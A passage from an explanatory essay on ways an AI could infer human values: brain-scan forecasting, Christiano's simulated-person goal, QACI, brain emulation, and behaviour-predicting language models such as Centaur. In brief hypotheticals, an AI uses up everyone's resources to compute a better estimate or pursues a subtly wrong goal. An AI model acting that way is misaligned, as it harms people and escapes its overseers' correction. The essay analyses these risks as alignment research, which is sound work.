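The comparison also slightly favours the brain models, because they had two inputs (the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex) and the choice models had one. With 36 films, a second input of pure noise would raise the figure by about three percentage points on average. All the percentages measure how well a model fits the options the researchers used to build it, so accuracy on new films or videos would probably be lower.

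### Why first reactions might be more alike

To explain these results, Knutson and Genevsky (2018) proposed that people first have a quick emotional reaction to an option, and then bring in memories, circumstances and plans. The quick reactions are fairly similar from person to person, but the later considerations are not. For example, most people may warm to a picture of a smiling child, but one volunteer then remembers that she has already given to charity this month, and another remembers that documentaries bore him. These thoughts affect their own choices but don't help predict what a stranger will do.

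The 2025 paper writes this as a sum. The value $U_{io}$ that person $i$ places on option $o$ has a part $V_{ao}$ that everyone has in common and a part $V_{io}$ that is personal:

$$U_{io} = V_{ao} + V_{io}.$$

If the nucleus accumbens mainly tracks $V_{ao}$, its activity should forecast other people's choices better than $U_{io}$ does. The personal parts of $U_{io}$ add noise in a small sample, and can bias the average if the sample is unrepresentative, for example if most of the volunteers are students with no money to spare. Scans should have little advantage when researchers can reach a large random sample, because the average of the personal parts will then be close to the population's, and it would be cheaper to ask people.

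If this account is right, volunteers' responses to the same options should be more alike in the nucleus accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex. Genevsky and colleagues measured this agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the films, it was 0.44 in the nucleus accumbens and 0.27 in the medial prefrontal cortex. For the videos, it was 0.41 and 0.20. Both differences are in the predicted direction, though they are not large.

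These scores match the standard formula for the reliability of an average over $n$ people, where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two people's responses:

$$R_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

With 32 volunteers and $R_n = 0.44$, $\rho$ is only about 0.02, so two volunteers' responses to the same films were almost unrelated, partly because a single reading is so noisy. Averaging over 32 people raised the reliability to 0.44, and averaging over 300 would raise it to about 0.88. Averaged scans can therefore help to forecast how a large group will behave even though each scan reveals very little about the person scanned.

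But the common part may not be emotional. In *Single-trial visually evoked potentials predict both individual choice and market outcomes*, Veillette, Heald and colleagues (2023) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity to the millisecond through electrodes on the scalp. They analysed the responses of 16 people to pictures from 91 Kickstarter film projects, 36 of which came from the 2017 study. They used activity from about a fifth of a second after each picture appeared, before participants had read any of the description, to forecast which projects would succeed. Given one successful project and one failure, their classifier would rank the successful one higher 55.2% of the time. The participants' own choices forecast success no better than chance.

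This supports the idea that some early brain activity generalises when choices do not. But at that point the brain is still processing what the picture looks like, so Veillette and colleagues suggest that early responses of any kind may be similar across people, whether they involve emotion, attention or vision. They cannot rule out a contribution from the reward system, because EEG is poor at locating where signals originate in the brain. The explanation may not matter to a marketer, but it matters for an AI meant to learn what people value, because a picture can attract everyone's attention without anyone valuing the project behind it.

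### Other markets

In a competitive market, other people's decisions constantly change the outcome. For *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021) scanned 34 people while they watched the price histories of 14 real stocks and decided, after each daily update, whether to bet a dollar on a rise. The prices came from 2015, but nobody told the volunteers which companies or dates they were seeing. The researchers then registered a plan to repeat the experiment and ran it with 39 new people and 14 new stocks.

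Nucleus accumbens activity forecast the next day's price in the first experiment but had no relationship with it in the second. In both experiments, the anterior insula, a region that neuroscientists link to uncertainty and arousal, was more active before prices changed direction. The volunteers' bets did not forecast prices in either experiment.

Classifiers trained on one experiment and tested on the other were right 58% to 66% of the time. Accuracy was higher on the first set of stocks, whose prices tended to reverse from one day to the next. The classifiers had the previous day's movement as an input, so some of their accuracy probably did not come from brain activity.

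The useful region differs from one market to another. Genevsky and his co-authors suggest that the nucleus accumbens may matter most when people pursue something pleasant, and the anterior insula when they try to avoid something bad, such as by buying insurance. That is plausible, but it makes a new kind of decision harder to forecast. Researchers can use past film results to check which region worked, but an AI forecasting whether people would allow the creation of conscious simulations would have no such record.

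The evidence is also thinner than it looks from the numbers of people involved, because each experiment tested forecasts for only a few options. The whole-brain model of 2017 was right about 24 of 36 films, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in thirty. The two Kickstarter teams also used some of the same projects. Studies of songs, small loans, advertisements and news articles have reported successful forecasts too, but *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements* describes the field as still limited in size and scope.

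Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Genevsky works, announced that marketers could predict successful products by "scanning the brains of just a few dozen people". The 2025 paper gives some support for that number. When the researchers drew random subsets of their volunteers, the link between nucleus accumbens activity and the crowd's choices typically became statistically significant at 14 people for the films and 23 for the videos. But they drew these subsets from groups in which they had already found the link, so this does not show that 23 new people would be enough. The crowds were also substitutes for real markets, and their preferences correlated at only 0.12 with outcomes on Kickstarter and 0.24 with outcomes on YouTube.

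An AI might try to predict brain responses instead of scanning people. TRIBE, a model that predicts fMRI responses to a video from its images, sound and words, won a 2025 competition with 263 teams. But *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) found that TRIBE's predicted brain responses did not forecast which parts of YouTube videos people replay. The paper had raised the possibility that such a model would predict the average response and lose the variation in reward regions that forecasts depend on. The paper tested a single overall signal, so predicted responses in one region might still forecast replays.

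### Immediate appeal

In the 2025 paper, the brain data came from the first four seconds after each film or video appeared. People in the crowd then chose between two short descriptions or decided whether to keep watching a clip. The scans and the choices both concerned immediate appeal. If the explanation from 2018 is correct, the method works because it leaves out what people think of next, including memories, their circumstances and long-term consequences.

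Extrapolated volition depends heavily on those later thoughts. A volunteer who remembers her other donations makes Kickstarter results harder to forecast, but she has taken a small step towards what she would want if she knew more and thought longer. Yudkowsky expected that CEV might leave out some of the ways people influence each other, and he did not want it to seek out "the most appealing trash-talk TV show", which neuroforecasting could be quite good at finding.

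*The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* found that anti-smoking banners attracted fewer clicks when they produced brain patterns associated with negative emotion and vividness. A campaign that wants clicks should therefore avoid such banners, but a frightening banner might be the only thing that would persuade a particular smoker who wants to quit. He may scroll past it today and wish next year that he had read it. In that case, the brain forecast would correctly predict his click but misidentify the banner he would have wanted to see.

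First reactions and reflective wants often agree. People who recoil from pain or hunger are unlikely to change their minds after a year of thought. Yudkowsky guessed that extrapolated volitions would converge most on the most obvious needs, and a common emotional response may be a reasonable first estimate for these needs. That response is less useful where people's first reactions are strong and their considered views differ, as they may over punishment or the treatment of strangers.

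### More people will not correct a bias

In Yudkowsky's invented example, the AI was 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. An ordinary poll can be that precise if it is large enough. When a share $p$ of the population agrees and the poll questions $n$ people at random, the 99% margin of error is about

$$2.58\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.8$, a poll needs about 2,650 people to bring the margin down to two percentage points. With 30 people the margin is 19 points, so the range runs from 61% to 99%. That calculation assumes the poll records everyone's answer correctly, which a scanner would not. The neuroforecasting studies also estimated which options would do better than others, not what percentage of people would agree to any of them.

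The margin covers only *sampling error*, which arises because a random sample differs by chance from the population. It leaves out any bias $b$ that all the results share. If individual results vary around their average by $\sigma$, the two kinds of error combine as

$$\text{average squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Suppose 80% of people like a proposal at first sight but only 60% would want it on reflection. An AI that treats the first figure as an estimate of the second has a bias of 20 percentage points, and $\sigma$ is 40. With a sample of 30 people, the typical error is 21.3 points. With 2,650 people, the error is still 20.0 points, but the AI can report with great confidence that between 78% and 82% of people want the proposal. Yudkowsky's range was meant to contain the result of a perfect extrapolation, so it would have to allow for bias as well as chance.

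Bias can also come from scanning people who don't represent the population. The volunteers in the 2025 paper were in their mid-twenties on average. Forecasts from brain activity held steady across crowds that were more and less similar to the volunteers, which is a reason to hope that unrepresentative samples matter less for brain activity than for choices, at least among people who work on Mechanical Turk. This result isn't evidence about the gap between people's first reactions and what they would want on reflection, because the crowds gave first reactions too.

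Researchers can measure a bias only if they know the right answer for at least some cases. The crowdfunding team knew the answers within weeks, when the fundraising closed and they could see which films had reached their targets. There is no record of what people would want after another fifty years of growing up, so an AI could not correct its forecasts this way.

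## Emulating a person's brain and asking it

A good enough copy of someone's brain could show what that person would want after many more years of thought, which neuroforecasting cannot. Researchers would run the copy on a computer, let it think for as long as it liked, and ask what it had concluded. It could answer in ordinary language, so they would not have to decode its brain states. This is the most demanding way of using brain scans to learn what people want, and nobody can yet emulate a human brain. The most precise proposal partly avoids this problem by defining the AI's goal in terms of a simulation that nobody has to run.

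The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made that proposal in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), where he defined an AI's goal as whatever one simulated person would settle on after very long thought. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things. Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling an AI.

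### A goal defined by a simulated person

Suppose the volunteer is called Ruth. Researchers put her in a closed room and record what reaches her senses (the inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$) and how she responds (the outputs $y_1, y_2, \dots$). In *What is paul-boxing?*, a later discussion of the proposal, Christiano describes this as putting a human in a box and modelling the human's input and output behaviour. *Superintelligence 21*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions high-resolution data about a real human, which could include brain scans.

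The researchers then define a program $M^*$ that stands for Ruth:

$$M^* = \text{the shortest program that gives output } y_t \text{ after inputs } x_1, \dots, x_t, \text{ for every } t.$$

They only have to define this program, not find it. Infinitely many programs would reproduce the recording, including one that lists everything Ruth did and then prints gibberish. That program would be about as long as the recording, while one that captures how Ruth thinks could be much shorter. Choosing the shortest program should therefore rule out the list and leave something that thinks like her.

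Next, they write a program $V$ for a virtual environment. In it, the simulated Ruth has a computer with enormous processing power and can make copies of herself. She might set a thousand copies to work on moral philosophy, tell others to look for mistakes, and take centuries over it. Her final output defines the AI's goal:

$$U = \text{the output of } M^* \text{ running in } V.$$

A *utility function* scores each possible outcome, and an AI that maximizes one chooses the action with the highest expected score. Ruth could write such a function and hand it over, but Christiano thought the process would probably output just a number, which the AI would try to make as high as possible. The number can depend on how the AI behaves, even though the result of a fixed calculation cannot change, because Ruth has enough computing power to simulate the real world with the AI in it. Her number can be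 a rating of how that world turns out. The simulated AI does whatever the real one does, so if the real AI behaves well, Ruth's number is high.

The researchers do not need a theory of which brain states count as values, because they leave that question to Ruth. June Ku's approach to CEV, as *neurotechnology is critical for ai alignment* describes it, does need such a theory, and gives a specific method for turning the competing, inconsistent imperatives in an actual brain into one rational utility function. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* preferred Christiano's design because it takes fewer positions on what morality is. The drawback is that the result depends entirely on Ruth and the conditions in which she thinks.

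### Estimating the answer without running the simulation

No physical computer could carry out the calculation that defines $U$, but the AI only has to estimate the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, compares $U$ to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly. Mathematicians can still estimate it, because the share of numbers below $N$ that are prime is about $1/\ln N$, or roughly one in $9 \times 10^{29}$ here.

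Mathematicians have proved that the estimate for primes is close, but there is no such proof for a prediction of where centuries of Ruth's thinking would lead, so the AI would have to rely on what it knows about people. That is enough for some conclusions. Anyone who has met Ruth could predict that she would give a very low rating to a world in which the AI has killed everyone. It is much harder to predict how she would finally weigh the suffering of animals against the interests of people.

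An AI might also decide that it needs a better estimate and use up everyone's resources building computers to calculate one. If it reasons well, it should foresee that Ruth would hate this, but it has to foresee this before it starts building.

Ruth could answer with an indirect instruction rather than a complete theory of value. Christiano suggests using the description of a human mind only to reach such an instruction, for example to do what people want and to ask them when the time comes. This makes the task easier because the AI could predict that Ruth would say this without predicting her views on every moral question. *Indirect decision theory* applies the same idea to decision theory, the theory of rational choice. In it, Christiano defines how good a world is by how good he would judge it after idealized reflection, and he is not convinced that people have to settle decision theory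 themselves before handing it over to an AI.

### QACI: changing the question a real person received

Tamsin Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, proposed a related design called the *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI. It also defines a goal by what a person would answer, but identifies the person differently.

Suppose Ruth sits down at her desk on Monday morning, opens a file of random data, and saves another file at the end of the day. The first file is the question $q$ and the second is the answer $r$. The AI's goal depends on what the answer file would have contained if the question file had contained something else:

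$$\text{QACI}(q') = \text{what would have been in place of } r \text{ if } q' \text{ had been in place of } q.$$

If $q'$ asks what utility function the AI should have, Ruth would spend that counterfactual Monday working on it. She could also use her answer to request another interval, with her notes as the new question. A long chain of such days could add up to centuries of work, though each Ruth would experience only one day.

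The AI therefore doesn't need a recording of Ruth's brain or a virtual room, because she has her own body, her own office and, if she likes, colleagues down the corridor. But the AI does have to find the two files in a mathematical description of the whole world. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else, then replaces that data with a different piece. Applied to other possible worlds, the function would return garbage the vast majority of the time. The hope is that when a way of splitting the world works for the question, the matching way works for the answer often enough to stand out from the noise.

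Leake and Persson wrote the plan out as mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, using probability distributions over possible states of the world. *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists finding the files as a separate research problem and includes work on QACI as a way to carry out CEV.

Christiano's design would fail if the shortest program were not really Ruth. QACI starts with the real Ruth, but the AI could find the wrong file or misjudge what she would have done with a different file. The second mistake seems likely to grow along the chain, because each day starts from notes that Ruth wrote only in the previous imagined day.

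### One person answering for eight billion

Ruth doesn't need to know what everyone values, because she could tell the AI to consult the living, or she could use her computing power to emulate other people and combine their conclusions. She could also ignore everyone else and write down her own opinions. Nothing in the definition of $U$ stops her, so the rest of humanity would depend on her goodwill.

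*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* calls the person chosen for emulation a "philosopher-sovereign" and predicts that the choice will be extremely controversial. Intelligence matters, because an unintelligent person might never notice their mistakes even with unlimited time, and nobody knows how much intelligence is enough. Character probably matters more. A brilliant person who despises most of humanity would be a worse choice than a fairly bright one who knows when to ask for help. In practice, the people building the AI would choose, and they might well choose one of themselves.

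Supporters have also suggested emulating a team of researchers. A panel can catch errors that one person would miss, and its conclusions depend less on who happens to be chosen. If 30% of people hold some view, one person picked at random has a 30% chance of holding it, but the view has only about a 10% chance of having a majority on a random panel of nine. This protection is lost if all the panel members come from the same laboratory. A panel also does nothing for the 30%, who may be right or may have interests that the majority ignores.

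*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* favours simulating many human brains rather than one, possibly all of them, and looking for a consensus, which is close to CEV. That would be fairer, but it requires data on everyone, and emulating even one brain is far beyond what neuroscientists can do now.

### How far brain emulation has got

According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, whole brain emulation requires recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its structure, and a simulation that researchers can connect to a body. All three have improved substantially since Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for the field in 2008.

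Complete wiring diagrams, or *connectomes*, exist only for very small animals. Biologists published one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In 2024, Dorkenwald and colleagues published one in *Nature* for the brain of an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. For mammals, there are only fragments. The MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in 2025. Shapson-Coe and colleagues had mapped about the same volume of human cortex a year earlier, producing 1,400 terabytes of data. A human brain is about a million times larger than that sample, so mapping it in the same detail would produce more than a billion terabytes.

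The working brain simulations are of the worm and the fly. Worm models with a simulated body and the animal's wiring diagram reproduce specific behaviours, and whole-brain fly models reproduce known circuit dynamics. These simulations represent a typical worm and a typical fly, but Christiano's proposal would need a model of a particular person, with her memories and opinions.

Almost everything needed to emulate a human brain is missing. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but most current diagrams lack the molecular detail that would help researchers work out what each connection does. This is partly why researchers have not yet completely emulated a worm, despite having had a wiring diagram since 1986. As of October 2025, no recording method had captured every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the smallest species. To map a brain at this scale,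 microscopists also have to cut it into very thin slices, so they can map Ruth's only after her death, and somebody has to record its activity while she is alive.

Porter expected emulation to arrive later than other kinds of AI, and so far he has been right. This delay is less of a problem for Christiano's definition than for a plan to run emulations, because his AI needs only the data, though it must have enough of the right data.

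### Does the recording pick out one person?

Some critics argue that minds are fragile, so a small error in the description would produce something that does not think like Ruth at all. Christiano replies that this fragility makes a person easier to specify. If a slightly wrong model makes bad predictions, observations of the real Ruth will quickly rule it out.

That works for errors that show up in the recording. Suppose the researchers record Ruth for a month in which nobody close to her dies. A program that leaves out how she grieves could match that month perfectly. If that program is shorter, the rule will choose it, and the mistake may have no effect until the simulated Ruth has to decide how much death matters. In a real brain, grief probably depends on the same machinery as love and memory, so leaving it out may not make the program much shorter. But nobody can be sure of that from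 a recording that contains no grief.

A rough calculation shows how little behaviour reveals about a brain. Suppose someone records every word Ruth says for fifty years, at 16,000 words a day. At a generous 10 bits of information per word, the record would hold about 3 billion bits. Her brain has at least 100 trillion connections. Most of their details surely don't affect her values, and much of what does matter is common to all humans. Even so, the shortest program that fits this record would have to fill many gaps with whatever is simplest, and it could end up closer to a generic human than to Ruth. Brain scans would help, but only if they recorded the details that matter.

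*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that decisions about what to model are also moral decisions. The author admits to being less charitable when hungry, which suggests leaving hunger out of the simulation. But people may care about others who are starving partly because they can suffer from hunger themselves. Someone also has to decide how long the simulation should run, and few people have useful intuitions about whether a moral philosopher needs forty years or four thousand. The author allows that the philosopher's views might eventually settle, in which case the exact length would not matter. But if they settled in the wrong place, a powerful AI could do great damage by pursuing a goal that is only close to the right one.

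### Madness, drift and outside pressure

The simulated Ruth may spend centuries with no company except copies of herself. She could go mad or drift into views the real Ruth would find repugnant, and her copies might not object because they would be drifting too. Her conclusions may depend on the order in which she considered the arguments. Nobody outside would see any of this, because the AI works only from an estimate of the result.

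Christiano's answer was to let the deliberation continue until it had probably converged. That protects against hasty conclusions, but a fanatic's views can also converge. Ruth could take precautions that a real hermit cannot, such as saving a copy of herself on the first day and letting it veto whatever her older self decides. But if she has learned something important since then, the copy may veto the improvement that the extra time was supposed to bring.

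Another answer is to keep each stretch of thinking short, so that no copy of the person has to live alone for a century. In *humans consulting hch*, Christiano imagines a woman with a machine that answers questions exactly as she would if she could consult such a machine herself, and so on. He called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it was the best precisely specified model available of a human's enlightened judgement, but also "pretty problematic". *Implementing our considered judgment* also starts from a very powerful prediction algorithm and needs no emulation. Christiano later said that the boxed human had never really been necessary.

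Splitting up the work among copies avoids loneliness but introduces a risk of copying errors. If each day's notes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a serious mistake that nobody later corrects, the chance of at least one in a century is about 97%. At 1 in a million, it is under 4%. The method therefore depends on how well the copies check one another's work, but copies of one person are likely to miss the same things.

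Christiano eventually moved towards a definition based on real people. He worried that an AI capable of taking power might still be unable to reason about the abstract 2012 definition, and that hypothetical people in strange conditions might reach bad conclusions. In the later version, people live in the real world, protected by their AI, and say what they want their own future to look like. They can pass the decision on to later, wiser versions of themselves. The new difficulty, he acknowledged, is that those later people may discover that something in their past went wrong and keep quiet, because correcting it would mean they never existed.

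The simulated Ruth might also come under pressure from outside. The opening post of *an argument against indirect normativity*, a 2013 forum thread, reports an objection that Christiano had agreed was serious. The post omits the details because the forum banned discussion of the underlying ideas, but the replies discuss blackmail. Roughly, if Ruth can simulate other powerful agents, she may learn that one of them threatens to do something terrible unless she chooses the goal it wants. One participant replied that a team of emulated researchers could notice this danger as easily as people can today, and could refuse to bargain until they understood it. That seems right for a calm, well-prepared team, but it is less reassuring about one person who has been isolated for over two centuries.

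### When the simulation is somebody

If a simulated Ruth behaves exactly as the real one would, she may also feel what the real one would feel. In that case, running her for centuries in a virtual room is a kind of solitary confinement, and deleting her spare copies may be killing them. The real Ruth can agree to the recording, but she probably cannot consent on behalf of a copy who wakes up in the room and changes her mind.

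*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes two dangers that AI developers should avoid: creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity, and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. With an emulation, avoiding either danger makes the other harder to avoid. To make sure Ruth's answer is safe to act on, the researchers would want to test her, restart her, control what she knows and keep her from communicating with the outside world. Most people would call that abuse if anyone did it to a living woman. Treating her well would mean letting her leave, but an emulated person at large with vast computing power is herself a danger.

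A good reply in defence of the 2012 design is that nobody has to run the simulation. If the AI only concludes that Ruth would object to murder, it has not created a person, any more than a friend does by guessing what she would say. But the AI has a reason to make its estimates more accurate, and the surest way to do that may be to simulate her in increasing detail. At some point the estimate could become a person, even though the AI never set out to create one.

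The cruder, non-conscious models that Yudkowsky prefers might be enough, since people often predict one another quite well without emulating anyone's brain. But his worry about systematic error matters more here than in ordinary forecasts. The AI has to leave out whatever makes Ruth conscious, which it may be unable to identify. If it leaves out too much, its predictions may be worst on the questions where her own experience would guide her, such as how bad pain is or whether a copy of her should have rights.

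## Building a model of a generic human from recorded choices and words

The modelling route learns from what people have already written and chosen, so it doesn't require a brain scanner or a simulation of a particular person. Language models trained further on millions of recorded choices now predict behaviour in psychology experiments better than nearly all the specialised models psychologists designed for those experiments. Language models can also roughly forecast how a group will divide over a survey question. They are much worse at predicting how one person will differ from another, and they become less reliable as questions get less like the ones in their training data.

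Even if an AI could ask everyone what they want, it would still have to predict most of the answers. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Konya, Turan and colleagues imagine that every person on Earth contributes one statement about the future and then rates everybody else's. At ten seconds per rating, with no breaks for sleep, humanity would get through 0.04% of the ratings in a year.

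### From predicting text to predicting people

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. The result is a *base model*, which will continue the transcript of a psychology experiment much as it would continue a story. Researchers can then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as records of what people chose. Finally, they give it a prompt that describes a situation, such as a 35-year-old nurse choosing between two lotteries, and stops just before the answer. The model assigns a probability to each option. Researchers can treat the most likely option as a prediction, or draw answers at random using those probabilities to create simulated respondents.

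In 2023, Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to simulate American survey respondents without fine-tuning it. They gave the model the backgrounds of real respondents and compared its answers with theirs. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but many later studies of simulated respondents use the same method.

To score a model, researchers look at the probability $p_t$ it gave to each choice that a person actually made, and average the logarithms over $N$ choices:

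$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t.$$

This is the negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. It is easier to read as a typical probability, $e^{-\text{NLL}}$. Someone who guesses between two options scores 0.69, which converts to 50%.

### Centaur

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They rewrote 160 experiments as plain text to create Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. In one experiment, participants chose repeatedly between two slot machines. In others, they chose between a certain 3 points and an 80% chance of 4, or picked the odd one out of three objects.

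The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They kept its 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total. They trained only the new parameters, to predict the participants' responses but not the instructions. Training took about five days on a single processor.

The main test used data from the one in ten participants held back from training. It compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models psychologists had built for particular tasks, such as prospect theory for risky choices. Three further tests used experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows the typical probability each model gave to what people actually did, converted from the published scores.

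| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments where such a model existed. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the structure of the game. The change to three slot machines was harder, and the specialised model did little better than guessing. However, Psych-101 included games with more than three options.

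The researchers also let Centaur play whole games, with its own earlier choices as input. On one slot-machine task, it earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. In another game, some simulated players repeated whatever had just paid off, some planned ahead, and some did a mixture of both, as human players do. In economic games, Centaur predicted human players' moves with 64% accuracy but those of artificial players with matched statistics with only 35%, which is some evidence that it had learned about people and not just games.

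Training on choices also made the model's internal activity more useful for predicting people's brain activity. The team tested this with fMRI recordings from 94 people playing one of the games. The improvement was barely detectable in a second test, in which people read sentences.

Centaur is a generic human model in the sense used earlier, because its training data, Psych-101, left out most facts about the participants. The model learns about a person only from what he has already done in the same session. Centaur's developers acknowledge that the data lean heavily towards people from rich Western countries.

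### What the predictions depend on

Critics soon questioned whether Centaur's predictions depended on the tasks in the experiments. People tend to repeat themselves or alternate, so a model could predict their choices quite well by continuing the pattern of button presses. Xie and Zhu (2025) raised this objection in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, after finding that the model kept much of its accuracy when given little except earlier choices.

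In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when they deleted the instructions, and on two when they deleted everything except the button presses. They also replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. A person would have pressed J, but Centaur went on predicting the original participants' choices and again beat the specialised models on all four tasks. Its accuracy fell in every condition, so it was using some of the missing text.

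Four tasks are a small sample, and Liu and Ding chose them because Centaur did unusually well on them. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test with eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101 themselves. They removed parts of the text in 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. With $k$ options to choose from, a guesser scores $\ln k$, so the share that remains is

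$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{reduced text}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{full text}}}.$$

$R$ is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing. Without instructions, $R$ was 0.84, which agrees with Liu and Ding's finding that instructions matter little. When Oh and Gobet also blanked out what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, $R$ fell to −0.12. With only the earlier choices left, $R$ was −0.26.

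This is good evidence that such models do more than continue patterns of button presses. However, the negative values mean the models did worse than guessing, which a lack of information alone shouldn't cause. The altered text probably confused them as well, so the drop exaggerates how much they had relied on the missing content. Also, Oh and Gobet didn't run this test on Centaur itself.

They then shuffled the order of participants' earlier trials. The predictions hardly changed in the odd-one-out task, where the order carries no information, but they did change, as they should, in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer.

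Even if Centaur reads the experiments properly, it may not choose the way people do. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique by cognitive scientists, calls Psych-101 a valuable resource but argues that predicting a choice does not explain it. It also argues that the model has none of the basic limits of a human mind and behaves implausibly when given simple manipulations or absurd instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) credits the method with freeing researchers from designing a new model for each experiment. But designing a model requires researchers to say how people reach their choices, which Centaur's developers never had to do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that interpreting the model's performance also requires carefully examining its training data.

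A model might predict a person's choices correctly without representing the person's beliefs. That would be good enough for a marketer, but extrapolation requires predicting what the person would choose after the AI corrected one of those beliefs, and the model may get that wrong.

Centaur's lead developers, Binz and Schulz, have since built a more transparent model called CORE from a few established principles of psychology (*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, 2026). It stores associations in memory, records mainly what it failed to predict, and forgets at a rate that depends on the context. CORE has only 452,608 parameters, far fewer than the number of connections in a fruit fly's brain, so the worry about accidentally creating a conscious person hardly arises. On new participants, it gave their actual choices a typical probability of 64%, against 52% for Centaur,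 and it did better in 47 of 62 studies. The comparison gave CORE an advantage because it had trained on other participants from these same studies, while Centaur had trained on an older and smaller collection. But CORE also beat a standard network of similar design, trained on the same data, in all 62 studies.

When Binz and Schulz simulated whole experiments with CORE, it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects. It reproduced all 11 effects on exploration (trying out unfamiliar options) but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgement, probably because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments. Binz and Schulz say that people can interpret CORE's principles but not its computations, so the design only partly answers the critics.

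### Models of particular people

Modelling an individual takes more information than one session of button presses provides. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each on their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a large social survey as that person would. People often misread the reported 85% accuracy, which is relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later.

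The 85% figure compares the agents' accuracy with the participants' own consistency. The agents matched about 69% of the participants' survey answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, and 69 divided by 81 is 85%. The reason for dividing is that nobody should expect a model to match people's answers better than they do themselves.

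A model can predict a person's answers better than her own earlier answers do. Suppose Ruth gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the other answer when she is distracted. Her answers on two occasions agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A model that always gives her usual answer will be right 90% of the time, for a score of $0.9 / 0.82$, or about 110%. Scores can therefore exceed 100%, and an agent at 85% has more room to improve than it seems.

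Agents given only a few demographic facts about each person still scored about 71% on the same scale. The interviews raised the score, but most of it came from things that are true of many people.

A larger set of written answers produced a similar result. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics, in four waves totalling about two and a half hours. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), digital twins built from the answers were about 72% accurate on questions the researchers had held back, or 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

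In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) then tested the twins in 19 new studies. They registered their plans in advance and compared each twin with its own human on 164 outcomes. The correlation between twin and human averaged only about 0.2, and the twins were only slightly more accurate than the same language model with no personal information.

A twin can score high on accuracy even when its answers correlate weakly with people's real answers. The mega-study measures accuracy by dividing the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. Suppose half the participants answer 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the other half answer 6. A twin that always answers 5 is off by one point out of a possible six, so it is 83% accurate, even though it gives the same answer for everyone and doesn't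 distinguish between participants.

Short descriptions of a person may not improve predictions at all. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They told the models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where these were available, and predictions hardly changed, even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter. This is probably because the models could already see the participant's earlier choices, which are a better guide to how she plays a particular game than her age is. An AI predicting her answer to a new question would have no such choices to use, and the interviews seem more promising for that task.

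### Averages are easier than individuals

Many experiments give two groups different versions of a question and compare the average answers. Digital twins can reproduce the difference between those averages exactly and still get individuals' answers wrong. Park and colleagues reported that their agents reproduced four of five published experimental results, the same four that their human participants reproduced, even though the agents missed almost a third of individual survey answers.

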